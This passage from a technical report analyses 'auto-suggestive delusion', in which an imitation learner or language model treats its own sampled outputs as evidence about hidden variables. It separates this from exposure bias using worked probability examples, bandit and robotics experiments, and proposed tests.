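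The claim also distinguishes the delusion from the problem that DAgger addresses. Ortega and colleagues point out that the expert's advice in DAgger matters less if the learner can already predict the expert exactly. But when the expert acts on a hidden variable, the learner needs the advice even if it predicts the expert perfectly.

The Alignment Forum post *causal confusion as an argument against the scaling* includes one argument for scale. Larger models compress their data better, and shallow patterns, such as a direct link between wearing shorts and eating ice cream, compress badly. So a large enough model might discard such patterns in favour of the true causes, in this case the sun. The argument is presented with low confidence.

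Even if the argument is right, it doesn't solve the problem. A model that understood the boxes perfectly should still predict "prize" after "box 1" in a text by an expert, because that is what follows in such texts. To use its understanding when it writes, it would have to register that it had produced "box 1" itself. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token and its intervened version as two different symbols, a distinction that plain text doesn't mark. Three binary symbols can form 8 histories, or 64 if the model also tracks which symbols it wrote. The researchers compare this distinction to a mechanism in the brain that sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, so that people don't mistake their own movements for outside events.

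Chat assistants receive markers showing who wrote each turn, and their later training may teach them to use these markers. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a base model was about as uncertain when reading its own replies as when reading those of other models, while its chat version was much less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading others'. So the theory's assumption that a model reads its own text like anyone else's seems to fit base models better. But lower uncertainty doesn't show that the chat version discounts its own words as evidence, since it could equally be relying on them more.

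Esanu is less optimistic about later training than Douglas and colleagues, arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces exposure bias but leaves the confounding in place. The box example supports Douglas and colleagues, provided the feedback depends on the hidden variable. Once the training data include the model's random picks and what it found, half of those picks are followed by a frog, and the prediction drops to 50 percent. Human feedback may not meet that condition, because a rater who doesn't know who wrote the paper may reward a fluent paragraph about Maxwell.

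### Where conditioning does no harm

The delusion requires a variable that stays hidden. Once someone has told the model that the prize is in box 1, opening the box doesn't change its beliefs about where the prize is, so conditioning and intervening give the same prediction.

In most real cases, the model has good but imperfect clues. Suppose a note names the right box 90 percent of the time. The model picks the named box with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, because it is that uncertain about which box the expert would choose. It then predicts a prize with certainty, but finds one with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. Its overconfidence is 18 percentage points, compared with 50 without a note and about 2 with a note that is right 99 percent of the time.

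A hidden variable can also be harmless if it affects the expert's choice but not the outcome. For example, an expert's taste in colours might determine which of two identical boxes they open without affecting what is inside. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition, checked on a causal diagram, for an imitator to be able to match the expert's performance. When the condition holds, standard behaviour cloning is enough.

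This problem is easy to confuse with other hidden-variable problems. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an eastward gust that moves a compass needle and also makes an expert turn right. An imitator that can't observe the wind learns to turn right whenever the needle points east. It misinterprets an observation, the needle, and could do so before taking any action of its own. Ortega and colleagues say that the self-delusions they describe are unrelated to this kind of confounding. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly distinguishes the "causal delusion" in their work from "causal confusion", in which an expert's actions correlate with irrelevant features of earlier states.

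### When the inference is an error

In the prize-or-frog problem, the location of the prize was fixed before the model chose a box. Many texts don't depend on a fact fixed in advance, and for those it is less clear that a model is wrong to treat its own words as evidence. The following example was invented for this report.

Two authors, A and B, each wrote half of a large collection of unsigned texts made up of the symbols x and y. At every position, A writes x with probability 0.8 and B writes x with probability 0.2. A perfect model of this collection begins with x half the time. If its first symbol is x, the probability that A is the author becomes 0.8, and the probability of another x is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

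| Text so far | Probability that the author is A | Probability that the next symbol is x |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| xx | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| xxx | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| xy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| y | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| yy | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Every x multiplies the odds that the author is A by four, and every y divides them by four. As a text gets longer, the model settles on one author and writes like that author from then on. It settles on A in half of the runs and on B in the other half.

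The probability of x, averaged over all runs, stays at 0.5. Half the runs start with x, and the probability that the second symbol is x is then 0.68. In the other half, which start with y, it is 0.32. These average 0.5, as do the probabilities at every later position. From any point in a text, the model's beliefs also stay the same on average. After one x, the probability of A is 0.8. The next symbol will raise it to 0.94 or lower it to 0.5, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each symbol is, is 0.8.

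None of these texts contains a mistake. Half look like A's work and half like B's, as in the collection, because samples from a perfect model follow the training distribution. The preference for x stops growing at 0.8, the rate at which A writes it. The model would produce endless strings of x's only if the collection included an author who writes nothing else, and only as often as that author's texts occur in it.

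Treating the symbols as interventions would make these texts worse. The probability of A would stay at 0.5, so every symbol would be a fresh 50:50 draw, and a text of 100 symbols would contain about 50 x's, whereas A's texts of that length contain about 80 and B's about 20. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* contains an identity that explains why: sampling from a mixture is equivalent to drawing the hidden variable from the prior and then continuing as if one had observed it. A model that conditions on its own symbols therefore in effect draws an author once and keeps to that choice, while a model that intervenes draws a new author for every symbol. Redrawing from up-to-date beliefs before each action is a poor way to write a page in one voice, though Ortega and colleagues note that it is a known method for exploring an uncertain world, called Thompson sampling.

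The model's inference becomes an error when something outside the text has already fixed the hidden variable. That can happen in several ways:

- **A fact.** Let x stand for "the medicine helped" and y for "it did not help", and let A's texts be reports on medicines that work and B's on medicines that don't. Asked about a real medicine of which it knows nothing, the model may sample one "helped" and raise the probability that the medicine works to 0.8. If half of such medicines work, this one still has an even chance.
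- **A user's intention.** Someone asks for a page about mercury, and the model happens to begin with the planet. It then treats the planet as the requested subject. This is wrong if the user meant the metal, but it does no harm if the user would have accepted either.
- **An assigned character.** A developer's prompt describes a patient tutor but leaves the model with a 5 percent probability that the character is curt. If patient tutors give a curt answer 2 percent of the time and curt ones 60 percent, a single curt answer raises that 5 percent to 61. This would be a sound conclusion about a stranger, but the developer's assignment hasn't changed.

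Esanu suggests that such models may represent the world less and less accurately. The two-author arithmetic supports a narrower claim. The model becomes more confident as the text of a run grows, whether or not it has settled on the right answer, but the share of runs that settle on the wrong answer depends on how uncertain the model was at the start. If the prompt leaves a 5 percent probability that the tutor is curt, a perfect model that receives no further information will settle on a curt tutor in about 5 percent of conversations.

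### When a model's own words are evidence

The rule that one learns nothing from one's own actions can also fail when those actions depend on the truth. In the prize-or-frog problem, the model's pick had no connection with where the prize was, but a model's output can depend on the truth through a calculation. Suppose a model works out whether 391 is prime and writes "391 is not prime" (it is 17 × 23). If a later step can't repeat or recover that calculation, the sentence is a useful record of its result, much like a note in a person's own handwriting.

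The correct update then uses the model's own reliability in place of the expert's. In the formula for conditioning, the factor P(a | θ) should be the probability that this model writes a when θ is true. If the model picks a at random, this probability is the same for every θ, so the factor cancels and the formula reduces to the one for intervening, but the factor remains if the model calculates a. Suppose textbook authors are right about such numbers 99 percent of the time and the model is right 70 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, the model should then give its own sentence a probability of 70 percent. It would give 99 percent if it read the sentence as a textbook author's, and would stay at 50 percent if it ignored its own output. The delusion is the gap between 70 and 99 percent, and treating the sentence purely as an intervention would discard a calculation that is usually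 right.

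## Observations that would tell the two apart

The same faulty transcript can fit both explanations, but they predict different results if an experimenter changes the amount of training, the earlier output, the information in the prompt or the label on the text. The table shows what to expect if only exposure bias or only auto-suggestive delusion is causing the drift.

| Change or measurement | Exposure bias | Auto-suggestive delusion |
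|---|---|---|
| 1. The model fits its training text better | Drift shrinks | Drift stays, unless the model learns the hidden fact |
| 2. Many runs start from one prompt | The average prediction can shift | In an ideal model, the runs spread out around a constant average |
| 3. The prefixes differ in kind | Unfamiliar prefixes do harm | Fluent prefixes do harm if they say much about an author or a fact |
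| 4. The earlier output is correct or arbitrary | It does no harm | It still shifts later predictions |
| 5. Someone reveals the hidden variable | No cure | Cure |
| 6. Evidence contradicts the earlier output | No built-in preference for the earlier output | The evidence counts for too little, because the model has already counted its own output |
| 7. The same text carries someone else's label | Little change | The effect depends on what the new source would know |

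### Better training and repeated runs

Exposure bias comes from an imperfect fit, so models trained on more of the same kind of text should drift less (row 1). A delusion comes from information missing from the text. Douglas and colleagues measure it as the KL divergence between the choices of an expert who knows the hidden state and those of a model that doesn't. In the prize-or-frog problem, the expert gives the right box a probability of 1 and the model gives it 1/2, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. More training doesn't reduce this, because 50:50 is already the best prediction the text allows. Adding a note that names the right box 90 percent of the time lowers the average divergence to 0.33 nats. Testing this on language models would require facts that no training document contains, since a larger model may otherwise have read the answer.

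For row 2, suppose a program starts 1,000 runs from a prompt about a paper, and the model initially gives Maxwell a 10 percent chance of being the author. A perfect model will name him in about 100 runs. If people who name Maxwell are right 98 percent of the time, his probability rises to 98 percent in those runs and falls to about 0.2 percent in the other 900. The average across all the runs is still 10 percent. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this the martingale property: a Bayesian learner that generates data and reads them back will, on average, predict what it predicted before. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of 100 patients. The average prediction for the next patient should be the same whether the model makes it immediately or first invents results for some of the remaining patients. If the average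 changes, the model has acquired "knowledge" without new data, which they call an introspective hallucination.

An imperfect model can break this rule. If it writes poor continuations after obscure names and falls back on famous ones, Maxwell's average might climb from 10 to 20 percent over the next page. Experimenters need to measure the spread between runs as well as the average. A model that ignored its own output would also keep a constant average, but its beliefs wouldn't diverge between runs.

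The test works only for questions where position in the text makes no difference. Even a perfect model's predictions change over a page of ordinary prose, since people end texts differently from how they begin them. Falck and colleagues found that the average shifted in long runs of generated data. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that it shifted over the first few repeated answers to a question and then settled. A shift in the average suggests misfit, but it doesn't rule out delusion, since an imperfect model can also treat its own words as evidence.

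### Which earlier output does harm

An unfamiliar prefix may give little evidence about its author, and a familiar one may give a lot (row 3). Drift from exposure bias depends on how well the training text prepared the model to continue the prefix, while drift from delusion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is from one kind of author than from another. In the tutor example, curt tutors give the curt answer 60 percent of the time and patient tutors give it 2 percent of the time, so its ratio is 30, however ordinary the wording. If both kinds of tutor use an odd spelling once in a million words, the ratio for that spelling is 1. Exposure bias therefore predicts more drift after the odd spelling, and delusion predicts more after the curt answer.

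Natural mistakes are often both unfamiliar to the model and informative about the writer. "The paper is by by" is unfamiliar, but it also suggests a careless writer who will make more slips, so either account can explain a further error. Varying the expert's skill doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found that behaviour cloning succeeded under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes. They point out that such an expert's histories look more like the learner's, which fits exposure bias. But a less reliable expert's actions are also weaker evidence of what the expert knows, so the delusion should weaken too.

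To test row 4, an experimenter could let the model make a choice that can't be wrong. Suppose a visitor asks for a restaurant, and the model, knowing nothing about the two in town, the Harbour and the Lotus, picks one at random. Both recommendations are ordinary sentences, so exposure bias gives no reason to expect trouble. But people who recommend a restaurant usually know something in its favour, so a model that treats its own pick as evidence will favour that restaurant when the visitor later asks which one has the better kitchen. Because the pick was random, any consistent difference in the later answers between runs that began with the Harbour and runs that began with the Lotus must come from the pick. The later question has to be about a fact, because a model writing a story that opens in the Harbour would have good reason to keep it there.

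Lucky guesses also help tell the two explanations apart. If the model guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper and he did, the text contains no error, but on the delusion account the model's confidence still rises from 10 to 98 percent without any grounds. An experiment that examines only wrong guesses would miss this rise.

### Adding information

Revealing the hidden variable should remove a delusion, because the model no longer has to infer anything from its own output (row 5). Exposure bias can occur without a hidden variable. In an example from Spencer and colleagues, a self-driving car learns from recordings of a human driver. A driver who brakes at one moment usually brakes at the next, so the car learns to rely on its previous action. One mistaken tap on the brake can then lead to another, even with the traffic light in full view. Latching alone therefore doesn't establish that a model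 has a delusion.

The test needs a control, since a title page naming Faraday will help any model name the author. The experimenter could add the title page to two texts, one in which the model has already written "Maxwell" and one in which it hasn't named anyone. The later predictions should become the same if delusion was the cause, but remain different if exposure bias was. The difference might even grow, because people rarely credit Maxwell with a paper right next to a title page that names Faraday. Matching predictions are therefore stronger evidence for delusion than a remaining difference is against it.

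Row 6 concerns evidence against something the model has already written or done. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out on 75 percent of pulls and each of the others on 25 percent. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent.

Suppose a learner pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary arm as on the best one, so the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any one of the others, should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert pulls an arm six times as often when it is the best, so a learner that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double after the loss, and they double again if the learner pulls arm 3 again and loses. Swamy and colleagues describe this as uncertainty that collapses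 too quickly for the negative feedback to push the learner to a different arm.

Exposure bias could also make a learner respond badly to losses, for instance because the expert's recordings contain few long losing streaks. But exposure bias gives no general reason for the errors to favour the learner's own choice, although a learner that had picked up the braking car's habit would also stick with its choice. An experimenter can distinguish habit from inference by measuring how much new evidence it takes to change a prediction.

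A coin of unknown bias is a convenient way to tell the two apart. Suppose a model starts with every possible bias equally likely and writes out 100 imaginary tosses, 50 of them heads. It then reads 8 real tosses, 6 of them heads. If it counts only the real tosses, the probability that the next one is heads is 70 percent. If it counts all 108, the probability is 52 percent. Both ways of counting give 50 percent before the real tosses, so the difference appears only afterwards. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a similar test, with prompts that add 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes to a coin's record and then ask for the next one. Some models may respond weakly to all new evidence, so the experimenter also needs runs in which the model hasn't written any tosses of its own.

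### Changing the label

Neither explanation predicts that a delusion will disappear when the model's text carries someone else's name (row 7). If the drift is auto-suggestive delusion, the model already treats its own words as though an informed person had written them, so attributing them to an informed person changes nothing. Exposure bias predicts little change because the words are the same.

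The predictions differ when the new label attributes the name to an uninformative source. Suppose the prompt includes a note that a computer drew "Maxwell" at random from a list of names. If auto-suggestive delusion caused the drift, a model that interprets the note correctly should return to giving Maxwell 10 percent. Exposure bias predicts no recovery, because the note doesn't change how familiar the name is to the model.

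In a chat model, a message's role label also changes what its text implies. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a probe that places the same message in three conversations, labelled as the assistant's, the user's or the system's (usually the developer's instructions). Restaurant staff tend to know the menu better than customers do, so a model may give "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" more weight in an assistant's message without detecting that it wrote the sentence. The model may also tend to reply to a user's claim but continue from the assistant's. Either effect could be mistaken for the model treating its own words differently.

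The model may also recognise its own text despite the new label. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model claimed authorship of its own output with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. In the probe with three conversations, however, none of 25 models recognised its own messages without an internal signal marking them as belonging to its role. Until an experimenter has checked whether the particular model recognises its relabelled text, a test in which relabelling has no effect could mean that the model treats everyone's text as informed, that it responds only to the words, or that it recognised its own text.

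### Why on-policy training doesn't settle the question

On-policy training trains a model on its own outputs, usually together with an expert's answers or the outcomes that followed. If it reduces drift, the result fits both explanations. In the prize-or-frog problem, records of the model's own random picks cure the delusion because half of them end with a frog. But the same records also give the model practice on its own histories, which should reduce drift if exposure bias is the cause.

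Ortega and colleagues derived a training method from causal reasoning. Swamy and colleagues note that, under the log loss, it is equivalent to one that Ross and Bagnell had already proposed as a remedy for compounding error. We therefore can't tell from the method's success which line of reasoning was right.

A better experiment would give the model familiar prefixes without showing it the consequences of its own choices. As a starting point, Spencer and colleagues propose keeping the expert's original recordings, using a simulator to find the states that the learner will reach, and correcting the training for the difference. One possible correction would give more weight to the recorded histories that the learner often produces. The model then concentrates on those histories, but their recorded continuations stay the same, so a prize still follows every "box 1".

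If further training on recordings reduces drift, exposure bias was at least part of the cause. If drift falls only after the model trains on the results of its own choices, delusion becomes more likely, but the experimenter would still have to check that the recordings contained the histories the model needed to train on.

### Other causes of drift

Four other causes can produce similar results, and an experiment has to exclude them:

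- **Context length.** As an output grows, the prompt makes up a smaller share of what the model reads. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), details of the prompt became undetectable in text that two small models had generated freely, although its language usually remained detectable. To control for this, an experimenter can replace the earlier output with neutral text of the same length.
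- **Copying.** A model may repeat a pattern in its context no matter who wrote it or what it implies. If so, "The paper is not by Maxwell" could make the name more likely to recur, just as "The paper is by Maxwell" does. A model that is drawing conclusions about the author should respond to the two sentences in opposite ways.
- **Consistency learned in post-training.** In the later training of chat assistants, raters may reward an assistant for standing by what it has written. The assistant might then defend Maxwell without giving him a higher probability. Experimenters can test the model from before this training as well, and ask for a probability in addition to a defence.
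- **Low-temperature sampling.** A temperature setting below 1 sharpens the model's probabilities. At 0.5, the program squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. A preference of 80 percent for one of two symbols then becomes 94 percent, so the output will contain too much of that symbol even if the model's inference is perfect. Sampling at temperature 1, without discarding unlikely tokens, avoids this.

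When a model plays an assigned character such as the patient tutor, the developer's instructions and the model's earlier replies both affect what it generates next. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) includes a control that runs a model twice over the same generated tokens, changing only the character instructions. Since the generated history is identical, it can't explain a difference between the two runs. To test the effect of the history, an experimenter would keep the instructions fixed and change the earlier replies.

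### Rival explanations or one problem?

Spencer and colleagues argue that researchers have blamed confounding for failures that come from limited data or an inadequate model. But they accept that a truly hidden confounder would appear as covariate shift (a difference between the inputs in training and in use) and would harm performance even with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues likewise treat covariate shift as the result of missing context. On this view, auto-suggestive delusion is a form of exposure bias.

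In the prize-or-frog problem, the expert and the model both open each box half the time. When the model has opened box 1 and must predict the contents, it is therefore reading a prefix that was equally common in training, yet its prediction is wrong. This view is right that training and generation differ, but the difference appears only when the location of the prize is included. The model opens box 1 with the prize in box 2 in a quarter of its rounds, while the expert never does.

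The delusion is a separate problem if exposure bias means only a mismatch between visible prefixes. If the term also covers mismatches in hidden circumstances, the delusion is a special case that more expert data can't fix. The reason is clearer if we suppose the expert opens the wrong box 10 percent of the time. In 5 percent of the recorded rounds, the expert then opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model will produce this combination in 25 percent of rounds, so weighting those recordings five times as heavily, and reducing the weight of the successful rounds to match, would correct the mismatch.

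But the same recordings would also fit the other game described earlier, in which both boxes hold prizes nine times out of ten and the person opening them knows nothing. In that game, the extra weight would make the model's predictions worse. No number of expert recordings would show which game the model is in.

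## Imitation experiments with a known hidden variable

Researchers can control exactly what the expert knows and what the learner sees in a game or simulator, but not in text from the web. The cleanest tests of the two explanations therefore come from simulations of robots, driving and slot machines. Roboticists were already arguing over a similar question, whether learners imitate badly because they mistake effects for causes or only because they meet unfamiliar situations.

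### The brake-light dispute

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. One version of the program sees the road and the dashboard. Another uses the same network but sees the image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first version learns to brake when the light is on. It has mistaken an effect of braking for the cause.

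Such a rule can predict recorded driving very well. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once in 100 steps, a program that brakes exactly when the light is on will match the driver 99 percent of the time. If the program drove the car itself, it would never start to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks, including MountainCar (getting a weak car out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Atari game Pong. They trained some learners with the previous action as an extra input and others without it. In the Atari games, this input was a small number drawn on the screen. The networks and recordings were otherwise the same, and all the learners predicted unseen expert moves almost perfectly. With more recordings, the learners without the extra input approached the expert's score, while those with it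 needed many more recordings to do so or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the expert's moves but made the play worse.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from experiments in the video game GTA V where only some learners saw the car's recent path. These learners predicted the recorded driving better than the others. But when they drove, they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

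Spencer and colleagues replied that these failures are all covariate shift. De Haan and colleagues had identified the previous state and action as the confounder, but the recordings contained both. When every relevant variable is visible, observing a state and setting it by hand lead to the same prediction of the expert's action. Behaviour cloning would therefore learn that drivers brake for pedestrians, given unlimited data, a suitable network and recordings that cover every situation. On this view, the car that copies the light was trained on too little data or with the wrong kind of network, and its few errors happened at the moments that mattered most.

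Spencer and colleagues' experiments support the reply. With 25 recordings per task, plain behaviour cloning came close to the expert on most of the standard tasks they tried. On MountainCar, where a score nearer zero is better, the expert averaged −99.6, the clone −107.8, and a clone that also saw the previous action −105.4. Seeing the previous action lowered the average for a two-legged walking robot from 5,349 to 4,451, but those scores varied widely. Spencer and colleagues add that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results where others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning performed poorly.

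They sort imitation problems into three regimes:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's behaviour? | Does the expert visit the states the learner will reach? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not a concern, since the learner can copy the expert exactly | Behaviour cloning with plenty of data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers questions during training, as in DAgger |

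In the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits any state at most C times as often as the expert does. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most C × u × e × T or e × T², whichever is smaller, where u is the cost per wrong action, e is the error rate and T is the number of steps. With C = 20, u = 1, e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 2 mistakes, compared with 10 in the general worst case.

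The reply is convincing for tasks in which nothing is hidden, and the brake-light car does have exposure bias as defined here. De Haan and colleagues still found a repair. They trained one network to act on any chosen subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the simulator, and kept the one that scored best. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes in only tens of runs. A variant that queried the expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores.

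However, neither group tested a variable that was truly hidden. A learner with an auto-suggestive delusion would also show the symptom they argued over, which is predicting well on recordings but performing poorly when acting on its own. Real driving may involve both faults, since a human driver often knows more about the scene than a car's cameras record.

### Locking on to the wrong arm

Ortega and colleagues removed every source of error except the hidden variable. For the five-armed gambling machine described earlier, they calculated the learner's predictions exactly instead of training a network. The calculation used the machine's payout rates (75 percent for the best arm, 25 for the others) and the expert's habits (60 percent of pulls on the best arm, 10 on each of the others). The expert pulls each arm some of the time, and any arm can win or lose, so the expert could have produced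 any history the learner might produce. The learner's predictions of the expert are therefore correct after every prefix, which rules out exposure bias in the sense of inaccuracy on unfamiliar prefixes.

One learner conditions on its own pulls, and another treats them as interventions. Each is shown in three runs of twenty rounds, and arm 1 is the best arm throughout.

| How the learner treats its pulls | Arm pulled most | Pulls of arm 1 in the last ten rounds |
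|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, first run | 3 | 0 |
| Conditioning, second run | 1 | 10 |
| Conditioning, third run | 2 | 0 |
| Intervening, first run | 1 | 9 |
| Intervening, second run | 1 | 8 |
| Intervening, third run | 1 | 8 |

Two of the three conditioning runs got stuck on a wrong arm. This happened because, as before, a conditioning learner multiplies by six the odds that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is the best whenever it pulls arm 3. Each pull therefore adds ln 6, or 1.79 nats, to the log odds.

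The rewards count against arm 3, but more weakly. A win multiplies the odds by three (0.75 divided by 0.25) and a loss divides them by three, so the log odds rise or fall by 1.10. Arm 3 actually wins only a quarter of the time, so the average effect is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1.10, or −0.55. The net effect of each pull is to add about 1.24 nats. After ten pulls with a typical share of losses, the odds have grown by a factor of about 250,000.

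In the first conditioning run, the learner pulled arm 3 nineteen times and lost on fourteen of those pulls. Conditioning on this record gives odds of about 31 billion to 1 that arm 3 is better than arm 1. Treating the pulls as interventions leaves only the rewards as evidence, and the odds become about 20,000 to 1 against arm 3.

Three runs per condition illustrate the effect but are too few to measure how often it occurs. The runs are also more repetitive than the stated rule would predict. A learner that samples its pulls from the expert's predicted behaviour never gives any arm a probability above 0.6, even when it is certain which arm is best. Eighteen identical pulls in a row, as in the first run, would have a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. The runs look more like those of a learner that always pulls the arm it currently guesses is best.

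The false belief would also grow under the stated rule, but more slowly. A learner convinced of arm 3 would pull it in 60 percent of rounds and arm 1 in 10 percent. On average, its own pulls would add 0.90 nats per round and the rewards would subtract 0.38, for a net gain of about 0.51.

In the scheme of Spencer and colleagues, the bandit falls outside the easy regime because the learner can't see what the expert sees. Once the state includes the hidden arm, the bandit is also hard in practice, because an expert would pull one particular wrong arm 18 times in a row only once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A learner that does so is in a situation unlike any in the recordings, but the only difference is which arm is the hidden one, and the recordings don't show that.

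### A sharp boundary

Swamy and colleagues ran the same game for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each of many settings. They varied how often the expert pulls a wrong arm and how often the feedback after a pull is false. Their "off-policy" learner treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them, as a model trained only on recordings would. Their "on-policy" learner leaves its own pulls out of the calculation. Both learners are exact formulas, like those of Ortega and colleagues, and differ only in how they treat their own pulls.

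The on-policy learner eventually matched the expert at every setting except the one where feedback is false half the time and therefore carries no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert at some settings but not others, and a slight change in either number could make it fail. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random on the first step and kept pulling it. After 2,000 steps of feedback, it was right in one trial out of five, the rate expected from random guessing.

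The arithmetic in the previous example may explain why the boundary is sharp. Suppose a learner keeps pulling one wrong arm, and the expert is right 60 percent of the time. Each pull still adds 1.79 nats to the learner's false belief that the arm is correct. If the feedback is false 10 percent of the time, it subtracts 1.76 nats per pull on average, so the false belief keeps growing. At 9 percent it subtracts 1.90, and the belief shrinks until the learner tries another arm. The learners in the experiment also made some random pulls, which would move the boundary, but its position would still depend on which of the two terms is larger.

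This contest also explains why a less reliable expert makes the off-policy learner safer. If the expert is right only 40 percent of the time, a repeated pull adds 0.98 nats instead of 1.79. The learner can then escape a wrong arm as long as less than about 18 percent of the feedback is false.

These learners are formulas, so the experiment confirms what follows from the theory but doesn't show that a trained network behaves this way. The original reports of latching, however, came from trained networks. Swamy and colleagues list cases, the earliest from 2006, in which driving programs repeated their own steering, braking or acceleration. Those cases had no known hidden variable, so any of them could be a habit like the brake-light car's.

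### Robots with a hidden target speed

Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control two simulated robots. In the first task, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner received only a signal indicating whether it was running too fast or too slow. In the second task, a four-legged robot called Ant received information about its target only after the first 200 steps.

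The experiments compared behaviour cloning with DAgger, each with and without access to recent history (the last five states and the four actions between them). Behaviour cloning scored worse with history on both robots, even though a learner needs some history to work out a hidden speed. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better in the states it reached itself. Both methods started from the same 25 recordings and had the same computing budget, but the averages come from only four training runs.

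The delusion account predicts the harm from history, because the history contains the learner's own actions, but the brake-light account predicts it too. The best available comparison comes from Spencer and colleagues, who trained clones on HalfCheetah with nothing hidden. Including the previous action made almost no difference, with average scores of 4,388 without it and 4,338 with it. History did harm on this robot when the target speed was hidden but very little when nothing was hidden, which favours the delusion account.

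The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups used different simulators and networks, and one supplied a single past action while the other supplied several states and actions. On Ant, the average in Spencer's experiment fell from 3,353 to 2,919 even though nothing was hidden, again with a wide spread. A cleaner test would give one set of learners the target speed from the start, keep everything else the same, and check whether history still hurts performance.

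The Ant experiment includes a weak version of this test, since the learner finds out its target at step 200. A learner that suffered only from delusion should then recover well, because it no longer needs to infer the target from its earlier actions. All the learners made smaller errors after step 200, but DAgger improved more than behaviour cloning, so some of the cloned robots' trouble probably came from exposure bias. A robot that has already stumbled is also in an awkward position even once it knows its target.

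Swamy and colleagues prove a general result that covers both faults. If the hidden variable becomes clear over time and mistakes are recoverable, an on-policy learner's long-run average shortfall depends only on the errors it still makes late on. The guarantee for an off-policy learner depends on the sum of all its errors from the beginning. They show that early errors can do lasting damage with an example that has no hidden variable, in which a learner falls off a cliff.

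### Counterfactual teaching

If the expert is available during training, there is a way to teach a learner to treat its own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues call it counterfactual teaching. For the gambling machine, it works as follows:

1. The training program picks the best arm at random and reveals it to the expert only.
2. The learner gives a probability for each arm the expert might pull next. It then draws an arm from these probabilities and pulls it.
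3. The expert names the arm it would have pulled at that point. The learner's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that arm.
4. The machine pays out, or doesn't, in response to the learner's pull. The training program also scores how well the learner predicted this result, and the next round begins.

The method is called "counterfactual" because the expert names a pull that nobody makes. Ortega and colleagues prove that, given a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the learner predicts the expert's action by treating its own past actions as interventions and their results as evidence. This is because the learner chose its pulls without seeing the hidden arm, so among training games with the same history, only the payouts are evidence of which arm that is.

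A single losing pull of arm 3 shows the effect. Before the pull, the expert's next choice is arm 3 with probability 20 percent. In recordings where the expert pulled arm 3 and lost, arm 3 is still the best arm in one game out of three, so a model trained on them raises the probability to 27 percent. In games where the learner made the losing pull, arm 3 is the best arm in only one out of thirteen, and counterfactual teaching lowers the probability to 14 percent.

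DAgger also has an expert label the learner's own states, but Ortega and colleagues point out that its design doesn't consider hidden variables. It differs in practice too, because it keeps the expert's own recordings in the training data. If half the games in the data came from the expert and half from the learner, the prediction after a losing pull of arm 3 would be 19 percent, which is between the correct prediction for the expert's games and the correct prediction for the learner's. The bias would fade as the learner's games came to outnumber the recordings.

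Swamy and colleagues found that, under the log loss, counterfactual teaching is equivalent to an older method, Ross and Bagnell's Forward algorithm. Forward trains a separate policy for each step, using the expert's answers in the situations that the earlier policies lead to. It therefore also removes the delusion, provided the expert knows the hidden variable.

Recordings alone can't replace the expert. Suppose a recorded game begins with the expert pulling arm 1, but the learner in training draws arm 3. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 doesn't help, because it probably comes from a game in which arm 3 is the best. Ortega and colleagues point out that the difficulty remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence. They regard learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions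 about what the hidden variables might be.

### A padlock with an unknown code

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert, in which the model trains on its own games and their results. In their Padlock game, the player flips one of 15 two-position switches per turn until the lock opens. Ten positions in the code that opens the lock are the same in every game, and only the expert knows the other five, which change.

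The researchers trained a small three-layer transformer on expert games. Each game was written as the starting positions, the switches the expert flipped and a token for success. The model could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the rest. It then played its own games. The researchers marked the games in which it missed the code as failures and trained it further on the results.

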